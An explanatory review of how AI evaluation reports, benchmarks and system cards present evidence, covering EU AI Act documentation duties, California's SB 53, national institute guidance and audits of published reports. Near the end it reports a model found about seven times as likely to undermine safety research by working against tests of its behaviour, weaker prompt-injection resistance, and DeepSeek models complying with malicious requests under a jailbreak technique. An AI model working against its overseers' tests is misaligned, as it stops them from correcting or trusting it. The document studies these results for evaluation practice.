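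Item-level results are also less reliable than they appear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own marking of models' answers with that of HELM, an established testing system. The two agreed on most items in some benchmarks, but in others they often disagreed about whether an answer was correct. When an adopter reads that a model got a question wrong, the result may therefore reflect the marking software rather than a mistake by the model. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of ability already presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. They want evaluators to state that theory, and releasing more data is no substitute for doing so.

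In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) cite research on communication between experts and laypeople, which suggests that highly technical information with little context can leave decision makers less sure what to do. They think leaders often need a simple "gist" of a system's value and risk. Their example is an "11% hallucination rate", which means that a model made things up in 11% of some set of answers. A manager can't tell from this which answers the figure covers, for which users, or under what conditions.

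But a breakdown of the kind Burnell and colleagues propose would supply some of that missing context. The objection is stronger against handing managers a spreadsheet of 10,000 answers, but nobody has to do that, because a consultant or trade body could extract the gist for each industry. Schwartz and Waters also point out that if a test never involved real users, no breakdown of its item-level results can show whether staff notice the model's errors or pass them on. To find out, they are helping to set up large trials of people using AI systems.

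### Presenting the evidence at several depths

A report could open with a summary and put the detailed data after it. The most developed version of this idea comes from Google, where researchers spent two years working with 12 teams on documents about datasets. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes the 22 cards these teams produced, which serve roughly the same purpose for datasets as model cards do for models.

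Each topic on a card has questions at three depths, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For sensitive personal attributes, the telescope question is whether the dataset contains any, and the team answers by ticking boxes. The periscope question is whether the team collected each attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it from other information. The microscope question is why the team included them and how that might affect the use of the data. Detail increases from left to right, so a reader in a hurry can stop early.

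Teams found the telescope questions easiest to answer, but readers got relatively little from the answers. Answers to the periscope questions were enough for simple decisions about whether a dataset was suitable. The microscope questions were hardest because teams had to explain reasoning they had never written down, but the answers helped readers assess risks and plan for them. Pushkarna and colleagues base this on their experience at one company, not on a controlled comparison. If the same is true of evaluation reports, a one-line conclusion at the top will be the easiest part to write and the least useful to readers.

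One of their cases shows why the deeper levels matter even to experts. A card for a collection of photographs reported that nearly 40% of the labels for a person's apparent age were "unknown", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. They learned through discussion that high figures were fairly normal for this kind of data. The team attributed the figure to the small size of many of the boxes marking people, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image. It then added a section on the boxes to the card.

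Pushkarna and colleagues don't think one document can serve everybody. They intended their card only for people with access to technical help, and wanted the least expert of those readers to be able to follow it. They recommend separate documents for the users of products built on the data. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes an additional document to describe the circumstances of an audit, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes one in which evaluators state which readers should use the results, for which decisions, and which uses to avoid.

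Teams writing layered documents also copied finished cards from similar datasets, errors included, or wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of an answer. Google Research's *Evaluate with Readers*, a guide to testing Data Cards, warns that people who trust a publisher may not read its new card closely, and so may miss how a dataset differs from an earlier one. If readers did the same with a layered evaluation report, they would read the conclusion and skip the evidence, and the best-known companies would get the least scrutiny.

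According to the guide, a good card lets readers reach acceptable conclusions about the dataset. This test works when an engineer wants to know whether data will fit into an existing system. It is harder to apply to a report on whether a model is safe to release, because someone has to decide which conclusions are acceptable, and the developer should not be the one to decide.

More fundamentally, layering cannot supply evidence that testers did not collect, and testers with different purposes collect different evidence. According to *Eval Factsheets* (2025), an evaluation can serve several purposes, but the priorities often conflict: people improving a model want quick, diagnostic tests, people choosing between models want standard ones, and people deciding whether to deploy want cautious ones. Suppose a tester has 600 questions and the model gets 90% right. If all the questions concern one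 use, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way. If the tester spreads them evenly over 20 topics, the margin for each topic is about 11 points. The first test is better for an adopter with that one use, and the second is better for finding weak spots.

### Letting outsiders check the developer

Scriven's worry about independence is most serious when a company writes the system card for a model it wants to sell. Some critics conclude that readers should give the verdict little weight and use the card mainly to check the company's reasoning.

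How little weight a developer's verdict deserves depends on how often the developer would give the same verdict if it were false. Suppose it would call a sound system safe 99% of the time, but would also call a seriously flawed one safe 80% of the time, because it had missed the flaw or had too much money at stake in the release. A reader who starts with a 5% chance of a serious flaw should lower it only to about 4% if the developer calls the system safe, but raise it to about 51% if the developer calls it unsafe. These percentages are invented, but the lopsided result doesn't depend on these exact figures. When a developer has a strong motive to reassure people, its admission of a problem is much stronger evidence than its assurance of safety.

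Some people who follow the AI companies expect system cards to get worse as AI speeds up research. Companies would have less time to test each model, and might test an earlier version than the one they release. They might also hand the writing to AI systems that are barely good enough for the job and can't yet be trusted. More of the argument would rest on trade secrets, and outsiders would have less time to study it before a dangerous model could do damage. The main worry is that if models become more dangerous, governments will be readier to step in, so a company that wants to carry on will have more reason to understate the risk, perhaps even to its own staff.

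This forecast could be wrong. AI systems could run more experiments and read many more transcripts than human testers, and companies may take more care over the reports as more depends on them. But the case for outside checking doesn't depend on the forecast, because companies already have a motive to reassure.

To judge whether a report's conclusion follows, a critic has to know each step of the argument, what the tests involved and what else could explain the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, describes a common gap in which evaluators may report that a model scored above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. A model that beats specialists has very different implications for safety from one that beats first-year students. The standard also quotes OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for deployment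 decisions, which would let readers check the reasoning for mistakes, whatever weight they give the decision itself.

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, considers ignoring evaluations as much of a mistake as trusting them. He lists many reasons to doubt test results, such as models that have already seen the questions and "human-level" scores based on an unsuitable group of humans. But policymakers who throw out imperfect results usually end up making policy with no evidence. He thinks even bad evaluations give some information, especially to readers who understand what the testers did.

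Critics can also do harm by attacking only the companies that publish. A weak report gives them something to criticise, but if they attack the company that published it and ignore a rival that published nothing, both companies learn to disclose less. Critics can reduce this danger by asking whether a company's rivals have disclosed anything on the same point each time they find a fault in its report.

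Outside checking may also make a developer's verdict more useful, which would give people who want a verdict a reason to support critics who distrust it. In the example above, if critics caught unsupported reassurances so often that the developer would call a flawed system safe only 30% of the time, a favourable verdict would lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the system is flawed from 5% to about 1.6%, instead of to 4%.

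### Where the positions conflict

Some of these disagreements disappear once each side says who its reports are for. The rail operator's managers want to know whether to try out a hiring tool, and the researchers who built OpenEval want to know whether a benchmark measures deduction. Different people can write these two reports from different data without making either one worse.

Manheim points out that auditors may need to keep their tests private so that developers can't cheat, which leaves the public and policymakers knowing less about the methods. But Burnell and colleagues want every test item released wherever possible. Delaying release helps with ordinary benchmarks, but it works poorly for tests that auditors want to use again next year or for questions about making weapons. Palia and colleagues would publish the methods and summary results and let authorised reviewers see the sensitive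 material. That seems the best available compromise, but the public would again have to rely on a verdict, this time from the reviewers, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

A second conflict is over the value of information that nobody is ready to act on. Manheim considers it formally worthless, so he wants company policies or laws that specify what firms should do with test results. Holmes and colleagues would presumably agree, since their process decides what to measure by asking what people need to know. But Burnell and colleagues would have evaluators publish thousands of results without knowing which will affect a decision.

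Decision-first advice is better suited to choosing tests and writing the opening pages, because additional tests are expensive and readers have limited attention. The advice of Burnell and colleagues makes more sense when evaluators are deciding what to release alongside the report. Once testers have run a test, publishing the individual results takes fairly little effort, and a result that is useless to this year's readers may matter to a hospital that adopts the model next year.

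## What governments and laws require reports to do

Lawmakers can ask for separate documents for different readers, as the European Union does. Its AI Act requires developers to explain their models to the companies that build products on them. A code of practice written under the Act asks the developers of the most advanced models to justify each release to a regulator. California requires developers to publish a report but not to justify the release. Laws and official guidance are good evidence of what officials want a report to do, but not of how people use it, because the office that receives a report may not read it.

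### Explaining a model to the companies that build on it

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, including the companies behind the large chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two documentation duties. A provider must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and must give this on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties.

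According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this is because one model may end up in a wide range of products, and the businesses that make them need to understand the model. Burnell and colleagues argue for detailed reporting on similar grounds.

However, Article 53 mentions evaluation results only when it sets out what developers must give the authorities. For businesses, it refers to the minimum contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*. These include a general description of the model, the technical means of integrating it, and information about the data used to train and test it, but no test results. A developer could supply everything on the list without telling a business how often the model gets a drug dose wrong. But the list is only a minimum, and developers must also give businesses a good understanding of the model. The AI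 Office could reasonably argue that a developer who has measured a serious weakness has to disclose it. The developer might answer that the details are a trade secret, which the Act also protects.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must normally give these businesses the documentation within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code recommends that they also publish it but doesn't require them to.

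Article 53 gives an organisation that only uses a finished product no right to the documentation. The rail operator considering a hiring tool, for example, would depend on the tool's maker to pass on what it had learned about the underlying model. (Other chapters of the Act regulate high-risk systems.) Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and other key details public, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

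### Justifying a release to a regulator

Models with systemic risk are, broadly, the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how their developers can meet the Act's extra duties. Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

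A signatory has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For most risks, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's system cards. It then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in the testing. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. If users have typically got 15 percentage points more out of its earlier models than its own testers did, it should act when the testers measure 35%. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but does not set its size.

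The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks.

The developer explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is a risk report. In it, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including any part outsiders played. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop being true. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to block dangerous requests might write that its reasoning fails if someone publishes a dependable way around the filter.

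This is the kind of verdict Scriven wanted, with criteria that the evaluator has to defend. But the developer chooses the criteria, runs most of the tests and delivers the verdict on its own product, which is the arrangement Scriven warned against. The Code is meant to compensate by giving the AI Office enough material to reach a different conclusion. The Model Report must explain how testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's best performance and, where applicable, how the results compare with human performance. It must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse to discuss. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which Samwald and colleagues intend as an aid to "independent interpretation" of the results.

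Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looks like but too few to check its results. If 10% of a model's outputs in an evaluation have a certain flaw, five random samples have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one flawed output. The official would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, but officials who see nothing wrong in five may not think to do so.

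The form of the risk estimate also affects how easily the AI Office can disagree with the developer. Samwald and colleagues allow either a label such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. An official who gets only the label can't tell whether the developer thought the risk was close to the next level up. With the ranges, the official can use a different threshold for tolerable risk, as Jeffrey's physician and vet did with the vaccine.

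Developers normally have to submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit it up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to include the justification and anything that changes the wider picture of risk, but not the full documentation of the tests. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's reasons for considering the model acceptable about three weeks before it has the evidence to check them.

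A developer must update the Model Report if something seriously weakens the justification for its verdict, such as a serious incident, a new tool that extends what the model can do, or a better way of testing the model. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Adopters could use these updates too, because a hospital that chose a model in January might want to know in June that the developer's original tests are no longer valid.

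But the hospital may never see a Model Report. The AI Office receives the full report, except for anything national security law requires the developer to remove. The developer has to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The public may learn more from independent evaluators, since signatories must normally give them free access after release. If these evaluators follow the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, the developer ordinarily can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

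CSET considers the Code's risk management process far more demanding than current industry practice and thinks it could improve safety if enough companies adopt it. According to the European Commission, the legal rules behind the Code, which cover general-purpose models, began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them against new models until a year later. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in August 2027. Because Model Reports go to the AI Office in confidence, outsiders have few ways to find out whether one has changed an official's mind.

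### Publishing, auditing and approving in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computing used to train it. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can provide this information in a system card instead of a separate document.

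Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways such as helping with biological weapons, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer could therefore publish everything the law requires about risk without reporting how often its model gives bad medical or legal advice. The section on intended uses may be the most useful part for an organisation deciding whether to adopt the model.

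California's law does not require the transparency report to argue that the risk is acceptable. Large developers must publish a separate framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework, but not merely for adopting a framework that tolerates a lot of risk.

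The European and Californian documents differ in who receives them, what they contain and whether they have to defend the release:

| Document | Who receives it | Test results required | Must justify the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | No |
| Information for businesses that build on a model (AI Act) | Those businesses | Not in the minimum list | No |
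| Safety and Security Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | The public | Large developers only, on catastrophic risk | No |

*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, gives a practical reason for a law to focus on whether a developer tells the truth. Evaluating whether a system performs as its maker claims lends itself to a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law often provides remedies for false claims. Evaluating a system against independent criteria requires somebody to choose the criteria. NTIA's example is unlawful discrimination, where what counts as a problem depends on the law and norms of the field the system serves, such as housing or employment.

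Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of a certain kind of harmful request, and an auditor who tries 1,000 such requests gets 940 refusals. The auditor can reject the claim with great confidence, but can't tell from this test whether 94% is good enough.

Outside auditors may soon do more of this work. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. This commitment is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. An audit of internal controls can establish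 whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether those procedures are strict enough or what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, the government would make the final decision on release, and the developer's evaluation report would become something like an application. A hospital or law firm would still have to decide for itself whether to adopt an approved model.

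### Stating the purpose before testing

The most consistent advice in official guidance is that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they start. The guidance mostly leaves open what verdict they should reach, or whether they should reach one. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, issued a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on tests that a computer runs and scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of the draft, describes its three parts, in which evaluators define their objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, and then analyse and report the results.

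NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, but it hopes that better practice will inform decisions about buying and using AI. It asked for comments from procurement specialists and business managers as well as testers, and the comment period closed on 31 March. NIST also cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. They are most useful to organisations short of time, money or expertise, and these organisations often most want someone else to draw the conclusions for them.

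The institutes in the NAAIMES network are working on similar advice. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists what the members agree on. They want evaluators to state each evaluation's purpose in the report and make the main findings clear to non-specialists, while keeping the technical detail. They also want each evaluation described separately, partly so that people use the results appropriately when making decisions. Cronbach wanted results kept separate for much the same reason.

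The members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. They also left open whether evaluations should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. A risk model helps connect a score to a release decision, but some evaluations, such as a comparison on a public benchmark, don't measure risk.

The NAAIMES network's longer guide, from July 2026, covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests, but not how to interpret the results or reach a verdict from them. It does show how an organisation's aims affect the choice of measure. In its example of a hiring tool, one employer may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, while another may care most about precision, the share of shortlisted candidates who are strong.

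Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them are strong candidates. Tool A shortlists 40 people, including 18 strong ones, so its recall is 90% (18 of 20) and its precision is 45% (18 of 40). Tool B shortlists 15, including 12 strong ones, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 80%. A rail operator that struggles to fill control room jobs should probably prefer tool A, but one with few interviewers might prefer tool B. Testers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.60 for tool A and 0.69 for tool B. An evaluator who reports only the F1 score therefore favors tool B for both operators, perhaps unintentionally.

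### Starting from the decision

France's national institute, INESIA, gives the most decision-centred advice of the network's members. In a post on working with limited time, computing power and expertise, it advises evaluators to start from the decision and the results that would change it. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should run quick, low-resource tests first, investigate further only if they find something, and state the limits of the work in the report.

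In the earlier example of two deployers, the one with 100 to lose would decline to deploy the system whether it passed or failed the test, so an evaluator working only for that deployer should not run the test. Starting from the decision is good advice for commissioned work. It is harder to follow for a public report, because the evaluator doesn't know who will read it or what result would change their minds.

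NIST has also drafted a method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces the draft (NIST AI 200-2), describes a four-stage process that begins with an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation combines "Events" and "Tools" that produce data about what it wants to measure, much as a decathlon combines several contests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests.

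The rail operator might have its staff shortlist real past applicants with the hiring tool's help, and use software logs to measure how often they override its ranking. The results would be directly relevant to its decision but of little use to an employer with different staff. Like the Context Brief that Holmes and colleagues propose, the method requires an organisation to know what it wants to find out and to have people who can design a way to do so. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

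A customised assessment still needs a standard for deciding whether the results are good enough. The Singapore AI Safety Institute stresses that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee that a model, or a system built on it, is fit for deployment. It offers two ways to set a standard when no universal pass mark exists. An organisation can list failures it will not accept, however well the system does overall, and fix and retest the system whenever one appears. It can also compare the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same job or with similar products.

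The list of unacceptable failures is the more useful of these when a single mistake could be costly, such as when a customer service chatbot invents a refund policy. But an organisation can easily read too much into a test that finds no failures. If testers try 300 independent conversations and see no invented policies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 1%. A chatbot that handles 10,000 similar conversations a month could then invent a policy in up to about 100 of them. The report should therefore include the number of conversations tested as well as the result.

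### What readers need and what evaluators should withhold

Canada's contribution to the network's series is closest to the explanatory view. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to share as much as they safely can, and lists the minimum a report should contain. A report should state the evaluation's purpose, which uses the results apply to, how the testers measured performance, which version of the system they tested and with what settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The institute wants this information to help people decide about deployment, but its list doesn't include a recommendation.

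Besides the example of a score of 83 and its confidence intervals, the institute describes other missing details that could mislead readers. A general knowledge test might ask who the prime minister of Canada is, so readers need to know when the answer key was written. If another AI model marked the answers, readers need to know its version, its instructions and how many of its marks people checked. A marking model that consistently misclassifies cautious answers as refusals would distort the score, and a confidence interval would not show the error.

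The institute advises evaluators not to publish test sets that contain dangerous information, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons, or techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They can instead explain how they built and checked the test set, and perhaps supply harmless invented examples. It also advises them to withhold part of any ordinary benchmark so that developers can't train on it. The withheld part may have to be large, because a developer could use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. This advice conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to release every item wherever possible. The institute says evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

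The institute's solution, which it calls "layered disclosure", is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get sensitive material under controls, and developers may get full details of the weaknesses they need to fix. Unlike a layered report, this does not let every reader see the evidence, so a member of the public who doubts a conclusion based on withheld tests has to trust someone who has seen them.

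Canada and the EU Code both restrict some evidence to trusted readers, but they have opposite defaults for publication. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish unless there is a good reason to withhold something, while under the Code a developer publishes a summary of its Model Report only if there is a safety reason to do so.

### How government evaluators report their own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models itself. The British government's founding document for it, "Introducing the AI Safety Institute" (November 2023), says that its evaluations will not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that the institute will take no responsibility for developers' release decisions. The government explained that tests might not reveal the full extent of a system's abilities or show whether its safeguards work. It still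 expected the results to help governments and companies make better-informed decisions and to give early warning of serious dangers.

Refusing to certify probably has a second advantage. If a government institute stated that a model was safe, the developer could quote the statement in advertising, or in court after an accident, long after the model or its uses had changed. A list of findings is harder to misuse this way, though a company can still imply approval by announcing that the institute tested its model.

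CAISI was much more willing to draw conclusions in its autumn 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST announced it under the headline "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks". CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

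The British paper declines to judge whether a system is safe, whereas CAISI judged which country's models are better. An agency can compare models without deciding how much risk is acceptable, because it only has to show a difference. The difference in compliance with malicious requests was far too large to be due to chance, and a business about to release a public chatbot could reasonably act on it. The broader conclusion about performance and cost depends more on which American models and which tasks CAISI chose. A US agency comparing American products with Chinese ones also has an interest in the result, and the Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose such interests.

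In 2026, NIST announced a testing programme called AITE, which scores models on data their developers have not seen. Developers choose whether to submit a model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version includes only a small number of datasets and tasks.

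## What published reports contain

Official guidance asks evaluators to report a system's scores and explain how they tested it. Most public benchmark results omit even the basic test settings. System cards contain far more, but researchers who have compared them with checklists or tried to follow their arguments often can't find the reasoning that connects the results to the conclusion.

### Benchmark scores without their settings

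*Evaluation Cards*, the largest audit of public results, covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It pools about 102,000 results collected by June 2026 from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers (the abstract gives 101,843 and the body 101,955). It uses software to check whether each record includes the details needed to rerun the test.

One review of published results required only two settings for an ordinary benchmark: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required detail. Tests of AI agents also had to include a plan and the limits placed on the agent, and none did.

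Some of these gaps matter more than others. A hospital can usually make sense of a score without knowing the sampling temperature. The maximum output length matters more, because a model that is cut off before it answers gets the question wrong. The limits on an agent may matter most, since an agent will often do better with ten hours to finish a task than with ten minutes.

Differences in test conditions may explain why organisations publish very different scores for the same model. Three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The model gets about one problem in seven wrong at the lowest score and about one in ninety at the highest.

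Readers can seldom make even this comparison, because 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In most cases, one outsider had run the test and nobody had repeated it. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Of GPT-5's 213 results, only 27 came from its developer.

Published scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with several sources, but in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where different organisations had scores on the same metric. The lower figure presumably includes many pairs with no matching metric to compare, so the higher one is a better guide. It may still be too high, because the software sometimes confuses one test with another, and correctly identified only 77.4% of 200 benchmark names in a check. One of the audit's examples is a score for Llama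 3.2 of 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so these may be two different models.

The audit found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, or about 3 fields out of 28. This is the audit's bleakest figure but also its least reliable, because the researchers took most of the documentation from summaries that another project had generated automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a summary had 93% of the documentation and the rest had 11%. A benchmark without a summary could get that 11% even if its published paper was thorough. The median benchmark had no summary, so its low figure mostly reflects how few benchmarks the other project had summarized.

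*Evaluation Cards* does not state whether any score is good enough for a particular use. Most of the records it covers couldn't support such a judgment or help a reader understand how a model fails. They are good for roughly ranking models if the testers used similar conditions.

System cards often list scores from different test conditions side by side. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, one table in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several companies' models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, but only the scores for two earlier Claude models are comparable with each other. A firm using that table to choose a coding model would be comparing the companies' test methods as well as their models.

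### Tests of chemical and biological risk

System cards usually contain more detail where the stakes are highest. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers both purposes of a report. Under the standard, reports should help readers understand a test by including a sample question and answer and explaining how answers were marked and how testers got the model's best performance. To help readers check the verdict, reports should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

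*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and they chose reports that were among the most detailed available. Usually, two of the researchers scored each test separately before the whole group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

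The standard lists 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 can apply to one test. Of these 23, 16 were each met partly or fully by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully and stating what results would have led to a different conclusion. For a single test, the Opus 4 report met at best 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, the o3 report 11 of 20 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

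A small omission can change what a reader concludes. The o3 report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, so a reader would naturally infer that o3 was no better at this. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's designers later asked both models to find every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The report stated which version OpenAI had used, but a reader had no way to know that the easier version might hide an improvement.

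The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

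The Opus 4 report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without printing any of them. The questions might test recall of facts or the ability to plan a long series of steps, which have very different implications for risk. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the dangerous details removed, which would reveal little.

These reports helped readers understand roughly what the models could do, but didn't let them check the companies' conclusions. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of committing to a formula. They suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would have pointed to higher risk, and say the company could revise this set later. Anthropic already gave thresholds for individual tests, but if a model crosses three of five thresholds, a reader also needs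 to know how the company combines the results.

Three reports are too few to describe the industry. Counting criteria also has the same fault that Cronbach found in total scores. A report gets as much credit for stating the number of questions as for stating what would overturn its conclusion, although the second is far more useful to a reader who doubts the verdict.

### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

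A reader deciding how far to trust a verdict also needs to know about the testers. *Audit Cards* rated 20 reports published by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025 on nine components. Each component scored 0 if absent, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Two of the reports cover OpenAI's o1, one by OpenAI and the other by the British and American government institutes.

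| Component | Average of 20 reports | OpenAI's report on o1 | Government institutes' report on o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 1 | 2 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Assumptions | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
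| Selection and payment of testers | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper prints an average of 0.56 for assumptions, but its individual scores average 0.60.)

Most of the reports included some information to help readers understand the tests, but much less to help them decide whether to believe the testers. Only three of the 20 included anything on how an organisation chose or paid people, and this was mostly about the volunteers whose scores served as a human comparison. Only seven described the testers' access to the model, their computing power or their time. Finding no problems in a week of testing without access to the bare model is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in three months with it.

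The government institutes explained their choices and limits more fully than OpenAI did, but also scored zero on selection and payment. Publicly funded testers have fewer financial interests to disclose. But companies grant access voluntarily, so readers might still want to know what the institutes agreed to in return.

None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would no longer apply, for instance after further training or a change to the tools around the model. The EU Code now requires Model Reports to include something similar, but readers of an old public report have to guess whether its results still apply.

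*Audit Cards* scores only how thoroughly a report describes the work, so a tester who explained that nobody had reviewed the report would get full marks for the review component. The three-point scale is also crude, because a 1 covers everything from a passing mention to a fairly useful paragraph.

### A reassuring headline

A report can include the important findings and still mislead people who read only its main conclusions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula examined the documents and did not test the models.

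The card contains several findings that Mythos 5 was less safe than earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute found it about seven times as likely to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards were worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. It also handled conversations about self-harm less well. Simula argues that Anthropic put these results beneath a reassuring headline without drawing attention to them, and considers this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

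The seriousness of the sevenfold increase depends on the starting rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter less to most users than one from 5% to 35%, though the smaller rise could still worry a company that runs millions of such tasks. Either way, only someone who read the full results had grounds to dispute the headline.

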